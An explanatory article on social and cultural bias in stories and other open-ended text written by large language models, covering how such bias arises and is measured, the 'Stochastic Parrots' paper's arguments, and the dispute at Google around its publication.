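# Social and cultural bias in text written by large language models, and the stochastic-parrots critique

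## What is social bias in open-ended text?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them for stories, reference letters, lesson material and plans. Such requests leave most of the details open. For example, a parent might ask for a bedtime story about a child who becomes a nurse without specifying the child's name, sex, country or temperament, so the model supplies them. Social bias in open-ended text is bias in how models fill in such details. A model would show it if the child in these stories were nearly always a girl and nearly always gentle. In 2021, Emily Bender and co-authors argued in a much-cited paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", that such bias follows from training on vast, uncurated collections of web text.

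### How a model fills the gaps

Developers build these models in two stages. During the first, pretraining, they run a very large collection of text through the model and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in the text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, lists its training data as public internet text, data from third parties, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI filters this data for quality, personal information and some harmful content. Such filters leave ordinary habits of speech in place. If "nurse" appears near "she" throughout the collection, a model that predicts the collection well will give "she" a high probability after "nurse".

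Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Developers train the model further on instructions, sample answers, and judgments about which of several answers is better. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in a June 2026 system card that its model went through "substantial post-training" and that paid crowd workers help by choosing the answers they prefer. Many current models also write out reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes this to reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever earned a good score. The model may therefore choose the nurse's name and home town in its reasoning, before it writes the first line of the story.

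The last step is sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is why the same request gives a different story each time. Early draws constrain later ones, so once the child is named Lily, the pronoun will almost certainly be "she".

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, a temperature of T replaces each pᵢ with pᵢ^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the nurse's first pronoun is "she" with probability 0.9 and "he" with probability 0.1. At T = 0.5 the split becomes roughly 99 to 1, and at T = 2 it becomes 75 to 25. Raising the temperature further brings the split closer to even, but no finite temperature makes it exactly even.

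In practice, models tend strongly toward certain answers to open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that, across 100 such requests, repeated answers from the same model typically had an average similarity above 0.8, even at a temperature of 2. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories from ten models with stories by human writers on a Reddit forum for story prompts. The models' stories resembled one another more than the human stories did, and changing the temperature had little effect on this.

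*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) gives a clear example of this. Hamilton and Mimno sent four models five requests that named no subject, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained a lighthouse and 26.5% contained the name Elias. The name's frequency in the training text doesn't explain this, since Elias appeared about 900 times as often in the generated stories as in a collection of contemporary English novels. Hamilton and Mimno also searched the 78,958 stories used in post-training OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public, and only 3,053 contained any of the eleven most typical words. A small part of post-training seems to have had an outsized effect, though they can only speculate about the mechanism.

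Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured the same narrowness across 20 models by calculating the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a first name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, that chance is the sum of cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) over all names, divided by N(N − 1). It averaged 7.3% under ordinary prompting, the rate that about fourteen equally common names would produce. Switching on the models' reasoning mode made no difference.

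Language models harm nobody by naming too many fictional lighthouse keepers Elias. But the same process determines a fictional nurse's sex and temperament, and there is no reason to expect those traits to be more evenly distributed.

### One story and three hundred

Suppose the parent's story comes back, and it is about Lily, a kind girl from a village in England. We can't conclude anything about the model from this one story, because a model with no lean would write about a girl half the time. Even eight girls in ten stories is weak evidence of a lean, since a fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten throws about 5% of the time. Finding 24 girls in 30 stories is much stronger evidence, since a fair coin gives 24 or more heads in 30 throws only about seven times in 10,000.

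In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked language models for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job. For each of 40 occupations, they generated 30 stories with each of three Llama 2 models and 64 with each of four Flan-PaLM models. They counted a story as being about a male if more than half of its pronouns were male, and dropped stories with no gendered pronouns. Those models are now old, but the same formula for uncertainty applies to any model. If a share p of n stories is about a girl, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 24 of 30 stories are about girls, the share is 80%, with a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. With 240 of 300, the margin is under 5 points.

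Counting shows what a model writes by default, but not whether it writes differently for different people. To test that, researchers use matched prompts, which are identical except for one social cue. The parent requests the nurse story many times "for my daughter" and many times "for my son". Since only the cue differs, any difference between the two sets of stories that is too large for chance must come from the cue.

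In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) compared stories that models wrote for sons and for daughters. They planned five stories for every combination of 16 models, 35 countries, 12 narrators (such as mother, grandfather or teacher) and the two recipients. That made 67,200 stories, of which 62,873 passed the filters. Words of agency, meaning assertiveness and achievement, made up 34.9 of every 1,000 words in stories for sons and 32.1 in stories for daughters. In a 150-word story, the gap is less than half a word, which is too small for a parent comparing two stories to notice, but across the whole collection it is well beyond what chance would produce.

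Muthukumarana and colleagues propose a principle for deciding whether such a gap counts as bias. If a request doesn't mention a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities or roles in the stories. This still allows personalisation, so if a parent mentions a love of horses, the story may include them. They acknowledge that their word counts reveal differences and show whether those differences match stereotypes, but cannot prove a restriction without additional evidence about what happens in the stories.

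Matching is weaker when the cue is a name. "Son" and "daughter" differ only in gender, but a name hints at ethnicity and often at age and class as well, so comparing answers for "Emily" and "Lakisha" cannot show which of these caused a difference. Names are still the more realistic cue for a chatbot that stores details about its user. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card includes a "First-Person Fairness" evaluation, following a method that checks whether answers change with the user's name.

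### Stereotypes and two kinds of harm

A stereotype is a generalised belief that links a social group to traits, roles or occupations, such as the belief that nurses are women or that women are gentle. Researchers disagree about whether the belief has to be unflattering. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey, put papers under "stereotyping" when they dealt with negative generalisations about a group. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) also counts positive and neutral generalisations, such as the "model minority" myth. The wider definition suits stories better, because the narrow one would exclude a flattering pattern such as a thousand stories about a gentle nurse named Lily.

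Researchers usually divide harm into two kinds, following work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others in 2017. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. For example, a model that sorts nursing school applications might pass over men. Representational harm lies in the portrayal itself, when a system shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it, or fails to acknowledge that it exists.

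Corvi and colleagues divide representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. By their definition, a stereotyping statement treats members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and treats some trait as a mark of real membership. It might imply, for example, that a girl who isn't gentle is less of a girl. A demeaning statement lowers a group's status without making any trait a condition of membership. Erasure oversimplifies the social world, as when no nurse in any story is a man.

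How much text a researcher needs depends partly on the kind of harm. A demeaning remark can hurt the person who reads it, whereas the effects of stereotyping and erasure show up mainly "at a distributional level" (*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, 2021). One story usually proves nothing, but a story that demeans a boy for wanting to be a nurse is a fault in itself, whatever the other 299 contain. A researcher needs many stories to show that men are missing.

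Corvi and colleagues also distinguish what a system does from the effects of its output on the world. They hold that text which reproduces a harmful social hierarchy helps to entrench it as soon as the text is generated, before it has changed anyone's mind. On this view, the harm follows almost by definition from the pattern in the text. This argument is open to challenge, because someone who thinks harm requires an effect on a reader will want evidence of that effect, which counting pronouns cannot provide.

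### What the word "bias" has to include

By 2020 there was a large literature on "bias" in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language. Blodgett and colleagues gathered the 146 papers on written text that they could find up to May of that year. They recorded each paper's stated motive and what its proposed technique actually measured or reduced, and the two often didn't match. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four had a technique that addressed it. Papers commonly measured stereotypes in a system and justified this by citing an effect on CV screening that the researchers assumed but did not measure.

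Motives were vague or missing in 16% of the papers, and 32% had no apparent ethical motive, only concerns such as system performance. Even papers with a clear motive tended to leave out who would be harmed and how. "Racial bias" could mean that a system's internal representations placed African-American names nearer to unpleasant words, or that a filter rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first concerns how text portrays people, and the second concerns how a system treats people who write.

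Blodgett and colleagues made three recommendations. First, researchers should draw on scholarship outside NLP about language and social hierarchy, and treat representational harm as harm in its own right. Second, they should state why a system's behaviour is harmful, in what ways and to whom, and what values that judgment rests on. Third, they should study how people use language in practice, starting from the experience of the communities affected, and question who holds power over the technology.

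Their case study, on African-American English, shows what the first recommendation adds. Speakers of the dialect already face penalties for it in American schools, in the housing market and in court, so a parser's errors on it are more than a technical shortfall. A filter that marks their tweets as offensive reproduces an old judgment about them and may also get their posts removed from a platform.

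Fifty-four of the papers in the 2020 survey studied embeddings, the numerical representations of words that came before today's chatbots, and only 17 studied language modelling or dialogue. Later reviews found similar problems. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a ten-year review that extends the survey to language models, found narrow conceptions of bias centred on gender. In the smaller field of cross-cultural bias, *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) found that a quarter of the papers it examined gave no concrete definition of bias, and only 45% gave clear reasons for their value judgments.

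Under the second recommendation, social bias in free text can be defined as a repeated pattern in how a model portrays social groups, or in what it writes for their members, where the request gave no reason for the pattern and we can say what harm it does, to whom and why. In the nurse example, the pattern might be that nine stories in ten have a girl in them. This gives a narrower picture of who can do the job, which harms boys who might have wanted to nurse, and also girls if the stories mostly offer them caring work. It counts as harm because of the belief that a child's sex shouldn't decide who can be a nurse.

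Such a definition depends on values, which one can object don't belong in a measurement. Blodgett and colleagues reply that calling any behaviour biased already means judging it bad. Even a purely statistical definition depends on values, because someone has to choose a baseline. Most nurses are women, so stories with the same share of female nurses as real hospitals are biased if the baseline is an equal split, and unbiased if it is the actual workforce.

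### Multiple-choice tests and automated decisions

Much of what developers report about bias comes from tests that are very unlike open-ended writing tasks, such as telling a bedtime story. The well-known WinoBias set contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and the model has to say whom the pronoun refers to. BBQ contains questions about people the text barely describes, each with a fixed choice of answers. Lum and colleagues call these "trick tests", because hardly anyone outside research would ask a chatbot such a question. The tests also don't show how a model portrays a character it has to invent, such as a nurse, because it only picks from a short list of answers.

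A model that does well on one kind of test may not do well on the other. Lum and colleagues examined seven models and found that the artificial tests were no better than chance at identifying the model whose stories, personas and language exercises were least biased. Those models predate 2025, but *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) reports a similar disagreement among ten instruments applied to ten frontier models.

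A model that screens CVs makes an automated decision, returning a score or a yes or no. The possible harm is allocational, and an auditor can count who got through. A story doesn't allocate anything, but some free text falls between the two. A reference letter is open-ended writing that involves many small choices about what to praise, and an employer may then act on it. A plan that divides work among named people is even closer to a decision. In both cases, the wording can be biased whether or not anyone loses a job over it, and a claim that someone did would need separate evidence.

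## What did the stochastic-parrots paper argue about bias?

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether a language model can be too big. Their argument about bias starts with pretraining data, which developers took from the web in enormous amounts, with little selection beyond automatic filters. They argued that models trained on such text encode "hegemonic" views, meaning those of socially dominant groups, and that these views harm people outside those groups. They also argued that training ever larger models uses energy and produces emissions, and that the environmental harm falls hardest on the communities that benefit least.

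The stochastic-parrots paper discussed models including BERT, which Google trained on 16 gigabytes of text, and GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 570 gigabytes. These models came before ChatGPT and the heavy post-training used for today's chatbots. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk about the paper, Bender (2022) describes it as a survey and position paper with no new data analysis or experiments. The paper's evidence comes from the 158 works in its reference list. Some steps of its argument are supported by data, and others are inferences.

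### Publication and the dispute at Google

The project began as a Twitter conversation between Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who worked at Google. The group grew to seven, five of them Google employees, and submitted the paper in October 2020 to FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The main reviewers finished before the press coverage began, so they did not know whose work they were judging. The conference accepted the paper in December and published it in March 2021. The paper lists only four authors, because Google made some of its employees remove their names, and Margaret Mitchell is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

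Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together, and both lost their jobs before the paper came out. By Bender's account, the draft cleared Google's internal approval before submission, and in late November Google told Gebru to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints emails from Gebru and from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Gebru told colleagues that her manager's manager had ordered the retraction without explaining what was wrong, and that she could hear the feedback only if her manager read it to her from a confidential document. Dean told staff that the reviewers had received the paper one day before its deadline instead of two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that Gebru had said she would leave unless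 Google met certain conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review, and that Google accepted her resignation. In a tweet quoted by Information Age, Gebru replied that she hadn't resigned and had only asked for conditions, to discuss after her vacation. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. According to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data, while a source said she had been searching company correspondence for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. In a tweet reported in Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), Mitchell wrote that she believed Google was punishing her team for the trauma of Gebru's firing.

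### Who gets into the training text

Bender and colleagues argue that even Common Crawl, an archive with petabytes of web pages from eight years of crawling, doesn't represent everyone, because some groups' text is lost at every stage between writing and training.

Internet access is uneven, so young people and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of the web. Developers then train models on only parts of it. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. These figures cover the people who could choose the links, not the people who wrote the linked pages, and a man of 25 may well link to a newspaper article by a woman of 60. They also cover only US users, many of whom may never post a link.

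The Wikipedia figure is a closer measure of who wrote the text, since the site's editors write the articles themselves. Surveys found that only 8.8% to 15% of editors were women or girls, but that doesn't show how much of the text they wrote or how the articles portray women.

Harassment and moderation then drive some people away. Bender and colleagues cite the sociologist Leslie Kay Jones, who documented several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them. Those who leave contribute less text, the platform becomes less welcoming to others like them, and the gap widens. Jones's cases show that this happens but not how often, so they can't be used to estimate how much text is missing.

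People who feel unwelcome on the large sites may set up their own, but a crawler finds pages by following links and is less likely to reach a site that few others link to. The paper's example is a community of older bloggers who write about ageism. Their blogs are probably harder for crawlers to find, but Bender and colleagues cite no check of whether they were missing from any training set.

The last stage is filtering. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep the Common Crawl pages that most resembled GPT-2's training data, Wikipedia and a collection of books, so Reddit users' preferences also helped determine what the larger model was trained on. The filter reportedly removed unintelligible pages, but nobody had measured what else it removed. Another collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excludes every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern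 sex, and a few are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The list also includes "twink", slang for a young gay man, so the filter would delete pages on which gay men use the word about themselves. We can't tell from the list how many pages were removed or who wrote them. Bender and colleagues write in the paper that this method will "undoubtedly" weaken the influence of LGBTQ spaces online, though in slides from 2022 Bender wrote "likely".

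Small losses at each stage can add up to a large one. Suppose a group makes up half the population, and at each of four stages its text survives at 80% of the rate of everyone else's. Its share of the final collection would be 0.8⁴ / (1 + 0.8⁴), or about 29%. The 80% figure is hypothetical, because the paper gives no rates for harassment, crawling or filtering. The paper makes a good case that the losses mostly affect the same groups, but it doesn't establish how large they are.

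Bender and colleagues' boldest claim is that, for American and British English, white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the general population. They cite no study that measures these views in both, and instead infer the difference from who writes, who links and who gets filtered out. But a young man isn't necessarily a misogynist, and a young sample may hold newer attitudes than the population on some questions. The claim could still be true. The demographic figures make it very likely that the training data is unrepresentative, but they don't show which opinions it favours or by how much.

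### Old text and new attitudes

Even perfectly balanced training data would go out of date. Social movements change how people talk, partly on purpose, and a model trained before the change keeps producing the older language. Bender and colleagues call this risk "value-lock". For example, a model trained on decades of text that presents men in nursing as unusual could keep writing "male nurse" long after hospitals had dropped the phrase.

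The paper's main evidence is a 2017 study of Wikipedia by Twyman, Keegan and Shaw. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, editors covered police shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and also created and updated articles on earlier incidents. This supports the premise that a movement can change the public record, including the record of the past, but the study didn't measure any model. The claim that a model lags behind the record is an inference, though it is hardly in doubt for anything written after the model's training ended.

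The training data also has gaps. News organisations tend to ignore peaceful protests and report dramatic or violent ones, usually critically, and a model can't learn about a movement that nobody documents. A newer crawl wouldn't necessarily help, because most of the text would still be older and recent changes in language would make up only a small part of it.

Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models fully and often enough to keep up with changing social attitudes. They thought that fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, might work if someone chose the examples carefully and tested whether the model's output reflected the new attitudes. By 2022, Bender was citing work by Solaiman and Dennison on small, values-targeted datasets as a "partial proof of concept". Every developer can now make such changes during post-training, so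 value-lock is a weaker prediction for a chatbot than for the raw models of 2021. A company's staff and contractors therefore decide which attitudes count as current.

### From the data to the model

The claim that models encode bias has the most direct support, because other researchers had already tested models for it. Hutchinson and colleagues found that BERT linked phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words. They also found that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction were overrepresented in texts about mental illness, which may be a source of such associations. Other studies found that BERT, GPT-2 and similar models were more biased against people in two marginalised groups, such as Black women, than their bias against each group alone would predict.

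Gehman and colleagues showed that models like GPT-3 can produce sentences with high toxicity scores even from harmless prompts. In GPT-2's training data, they found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums. Bender and colleagues repeat these counts without giving a total for comparison. The counts show that such material was in the training data, but not that it caused any particular sentence. Many of the cited studies conclude that the bias reflects the training data, but testing that directly would require changing the data and seeing whether the bias changed.

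Bender and colleagues go further and predict that models will "reproduce and even amplify" the biases in their input. If 80% of the nurses in the training text are women, a model whose stories have 80% female nurses reproduces the pattern, and one whose stories have 95% amplifies it. Distinguishing the two requires taking the same measurement on the training text and the output, and none of the findings that Bender and colleagues describe do this. Amplification is still plausible, because if "she" is already more likely than "he", sampling at a low temperature makes it more likely still.

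### Why testing cannot find every bias

Testing each model before release can reveal biases that developers could then repair. Bender and colleagues value such testing but give three reasons why the tests cannot find every bias.

The tools used to measure bias may themselves be biased. Auditors usually score a model's text with other software, and published research has found that one widely used tool, Perspective API, gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mentioned a marginalised group or contained certain names. An audit that relied on it might give a harmless story a worse score because one character is a gay nurse. This problem also weakens some of the paper's evidence, since Gehman and colleagues' result consists of toxicity scores.

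Auditors also have to know which biases to look for. Most of the studies that Bender and colleagues cite start from categories that US law protects, such as race and gender as Americans understand them. A test built on those categories would probably miss caste prejudice. This argument rests more on logic than on data, and it is hard to dispute, because a test for one kind of bias can't rule out another.

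The last reason is that people disagree about what counts as a fault. The #MeToo movement changed many people's minds about which sexual remarks are acceptable, and a Pew survey found that men and women judge online sexual harassment differently. Software that detects "inappropriate" remarks must therefore apply a standard that some people reject. Bender and colleagues conclude that an audit is always relative to a social setting and a point of view. Audits are still useful, because an auditor can state a standard and measure a model against it, but no auditor can certify a model as free of bias for everyone.

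Dean complained that the paper ignored research on reducing bias. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that the draft mentioned several efforts to measure bias but argued that they were not enough. The published version still discusses finding bias far more than removing it from a finished model.

### Documentation debt, and whether size matters

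If tests of the finished model can't catch every bias, people need to know what data it was trained on. Bender and colleagues warn of "documentation debt", which developers incur when they build a dataset that is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Without a record of the dataset's contents, nobody can trace a bias to its source or hold anyone to account for it.

GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text come to about 95 billion words, at six bytes per English word. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need around 720 years to finish. Documenting the data doesn't require reading all of it, though. A random sample of a few thousand passages about nurses would give a good estimate of how many call the nurse "she". Sampling works less well for rare material, and the groups the paper is concerned with are often rare in the data. Bender and colleagues don't discuss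 sampling, so they assert that the data is "too large to document" without showing it.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed most of the paper but objected to its emphasis on size. He argued that a small model trained on bad text is just as biased, and that the part on training data shows that size does not guarantee diversity, not that size is bad. If someone managed to collect a very large amount of good text, there would be no reason to expect a model trained on it to be worse than one trained on a small amount.

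Goldberg is right that skewed participation and crude filters would distort a small web collection as well. He is less convincing when he writes that the paper never explains why a large training set is bad, because documentation debt is such an explanation. Documenting a dataset costs more as it grows, so for any given budget there is a size beyond which the developer no longer knows what the dataset contains. More money or better tools would raise that limit, however. "Too big" then means too big for the documentation budget, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests.

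### The harms it predicted

Bender and colleagues argue that biased machine-written text matters because people read it as though someone meant it. They describe a language model as a system that joins word forms by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers still look for an author's intention in the text, so a stereotype in it has much the same force as one written by a person, even though nobody is accountable for it.

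The biases range from overt to barely visible. The most overt are racial slurs. Contested phrases, such as "illegals" for undocumented immigrants, fall in the middle. The subtlest include writing "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are normally men, or calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum". A blocklist can catch some slurs but can't detect this use of "tantrum", because the word is harmless in other contexts. Subtle biases matter most in stories and letters, where a model can stereotype a character without using an offensive word.

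"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" predicts two kinds of harm from such text. Readers in the stereotyped group may suffer directly, through repeated small slights or "stereotype threat", the pressure of fearing that one will confirm a stereotype. Other readers may pick up the stereotype, or have an old one strengthened, and then discriminate, knowingly or not, so that someone loses an opportunity. For example, a hiring manager raised on stories about female nurses might turn down a man for a nursing job without realizing why.

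Here the paper relies on inference more than anywhere else. It cites psychological research on people for slights and stereotype threat, and legal scholarship for discrimination. None of these works tested whether text from a language model changes its readers, which would need separate experiments. The authors accordingly ask what risks follow "if" such text goes out into the world.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also predicted a loop in which people publish text from a model, developers later collect it from the web, and the next model learns the stereotypes in it. It was safe to predict that machine-written text would enter later collections. Whether the bias grows with each round depends on whether models amplify the stereotypes in their training data, and on how much of the new text comes from models. If a model only reproduces the proportions in its training data, the loop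 preserves a stereotype without increasing it.

A system that uses a language model to sort documents or people may also pass the model's biases into its decisions without the user or the person judged knowing. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives this as its main example of allocational harm and calls it "especially pernicious" because it is largely invisible.

Goldberg objected that the list of harms assumes a particular view of how a model ought to write. He argued that a model of human language might rightly reflect language as people use it, including slurs, which toxicity filters have to recognise and novelists use in dialogue. He thought the paper should have presented its view as a political opinion and acknowledged the alternative. Readers replied that the passage describes what can go wrong rather than prescribing a rule for every model. One of them also repeated Bender's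 point that web text isn't a natural sample of how people use language. This seems the better answer, because even a developer who wants a model to reflect actual usage would need more representative text than a web crawl provides. It doesn't settle what the model should do with patterns that really are common in people's language.

### What the authors proposed

To avoid documentation debt, Bender and colleagues mainly recommend that developers budget for documentation when planning a dataset, and collect only as much data as they can thoroughly document within that budget. Developers would then choose what to include, instead of following the usual practice of gathering everything within reach and deleting what looks bad. Bender and colleagues also suggest seeking out communities that write little online, and point to historians who record oral testimony because colonial views dominate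 the written archives.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends documentation frameworks that three of its co-authors had helped to devise, namely Bender's "data statements", Gebru's "datasheets" and Mitchell's "model cards". The documents should state why the developers chose the data, what uses the model suits, and who might be harmed by its errors. Before development starts, the team should also hold a "pre-mortem", in which members imagine that the project has failed and work out why. At this stage, they should also consult the people whom the system will affect, including those who will never use it.

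Bender and colleagues do not test any of this, and they cite no case in which a developer trained a language model on a smaller, fully documented collection and got less biased stories. Documentation does not change a model unless someone acts on it. For example, a datasheet can record that nine in ten nurses in a collection are women, but recording this does not change the proportion.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also considers what people might lose if developers stopped making models larger. Better language models had improved speech recognition, which gives deaf people automatic captions. The paper replies that there may be other ways to improve captions, and that the largest models were too slow for live speech anyway. It adds that if large models proved essential, developers could keep them for such uses and limit the harm from generated text, perhaps with a hidden watermark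 that identifies it as synthetic.

Developers kept building larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and by April 2022 Google's PaLM had 540 billion. When Bender reviewed the paper's influence that September, she answered "Yes, but…" to the question of whether documentation had become more common. The practice still varies widely. OpenAI names only a few broad categories of training data for GPT-5.6, whereas the makers of OLMo 3 have published their training data.

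## How is bias in free text measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers measure bias in free text by generating many texts from matched prompts, scoring each text, usually with software, and comparing the groups' average scores, with an estimate of the error. Choices at each step can change the result, and two careful studies of the same model can disagree because they measure different things.

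### Choosing the prompts and the cue

The first large test sets for free text gave a model the opening of a sentence to continue, because the models of the time could not reliably follow instructions. Gehman and colleagues' findings on toxicity came from RealToxicityPrompts (2020), a set of about 100,000 openings from web pages. Dhamala and colleagues released BOLD in 2021, with about 23,000 openings from Wikipedia on professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. Giskard's *StereoTales*, which describes a newer test based on stories, presents BOLD as an early attempt to study what models write when they aren't asked directly about stereotypes. Both sets are now mainly of historical interest because people give chatbots requests rather than unfinished sentences.

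Newer tests give the model requests. Some researchers write a template, such as "Write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a nurse", and swap in other occupations. Others use prompts from real users. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. Real prompts show how often a bias comes up in practice, but they give the researcher less control than a template does, and outsiders can't rerun a test on private chats.

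Measured bias also depends on how the model receives the cue. Eloundou and colleagues varied the user's first name, which ChatGPT can get from a profile the user writes (Custom Instructions) or from details it has saved from earlier chats (Memory). Across 66 kinds of task, GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful gender stereotypes was roughly twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions. Testing only Custom Instructions would therefore have underestimated the bias for users whose names were in Memory.

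Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter just as much. One user had asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested a different mix of education and engineering projects depending on which of two names the user had. When Eloundou and colleagues replaced "5" with "some", the mix became the same for both names. The usual margin of error doesn't cover this, because it only describes how much the result would vary if the researcher sent the same prompt again. A study therefore needs several wordings of a prompt as well as many texts.

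### Scoring with classifiers

Most studies score text automatically because a sample of a hundred thousand stories is too large for people to read. The oldest method uses a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Toxicity classifiers such as Perspective API estimate how likely readers are to find a text abusive. Bender and colleagues objected that Perspective API gave higher toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mention marginalised groups, and their objection applies to any study that relies on it.

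Toxicity scores also reveal little about current chatbots, which are rarely abusive. The GPT-5 system card (2025) reports that recent models score almost perfectly on OpenAI's standard test of refusing requests for hateful and other disallowed content, so the test no longer distinguishes well between them. Toxicity scores have the same problem with ordinary requests, such as requests for stories, because a thousand stories about a gentle nurse named Lily could be heavily stereotyped without containing an abusive word.

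Sentiment classifiers estimate whether a text is positive or negative overall. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) proposed scoring "regard" instead, meaning whether a text leads people to think well or badly of the group it mentions. The paper argued that sentiment is the wrong measure because a sentence's tone can differ from how it portrays a person. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but portrays XYZ favorably. "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" has no emotional words, and two popular sentiment programs rated it neutral, although most people would think less of XYZ after reading it.

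To test the idea, they wrote ten sentence openings, five about jobs ("The woman worked as") and five about reputation ("The gay person was known for"). Three people rated each of 360 continuations for both sentiment and regard, with the group's name hidden. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.95 for reputation but only 0.70 for jobs, probably because sentences about reputation often contain words like "kind" and "lazy", while a job title can carry low status without any negative word.

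Sheng and colleagues then trained a classifier to score regard and applied it to text from GPT-2, with 500 samples for each group and type of opening. In sentences about both reputation and jobs, the model wrote more negatively about Black people than white people, and about gay people than straight people. It wrote more negatively about men than women in the sentences about reputation, but more negatively about women in those about jobs, where the word "prostitute" came up often. The gaps in negative scores were wider for regard than for sentiment, so studies that used sentiment alone may have underestimated the bias.

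GPT-2 had no post-training, and its results don't describe current chatbots. *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) found that twelve newer models tended to favour women slightly in decisions and when judging couples' arguments.

The regard classifier was trained on only 212 sentences. It was right just under 80% of the time on 30 others, so few that its true accuracy could be about 15 points higher or lower. A larger problem is that regard runs only from negative to positive, so the classifier can't detect a flattering stereotype and would give all thousand stories about Lily good scores.

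### Pronouns, human raters and model judges

Lum and colleagues counted pronouns in their bedtime stories, a method that needs no classifier and that anyone can check by hand. Pikuliak uses similarly simple rules throughout GenderBench and avoids using language models as judges because their scores may be biased and hard to reproduce.

Pronouns show a character's gender but not how the story portrays the character, so a story about a brave female nurse and one about a timid female nurse get the same label. A study that drops stories without gendered pronouns also excludes much of the output of a model that refers to many characters as "they". To measure portrayal, researchers often count words from lists of traits, and in plans they can count who is given which task.

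Human raters can judge portrayal directly, and researchers use them to check the other methods, but raters often disagree with one another. Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sheng and colleagues' raters reached 0.67 for regard, even after the researchers dropped every category except positive, neutral and negative. Human rating is also slow, and it would mean showing people's private chats to strangers.

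Many researchers therefore ask a language model to do the rating. Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a user's request with two answers, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's. When they told GPT-4o which answer went to whom, it called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the names. They fixed much of this by hiding the names and asking whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. They also asked each question twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, since models can prefer whichever answer comes first.

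A diverse group of paid raters assessed a sample of answers to public prompts to check the judge. For gender, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the raters' average. For race, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The judge's scores were also far too confident about small differences of style. In one pair of grammar corrections, the judge scored one as certain to use simpler language, but 55% of the human preference went to the other.

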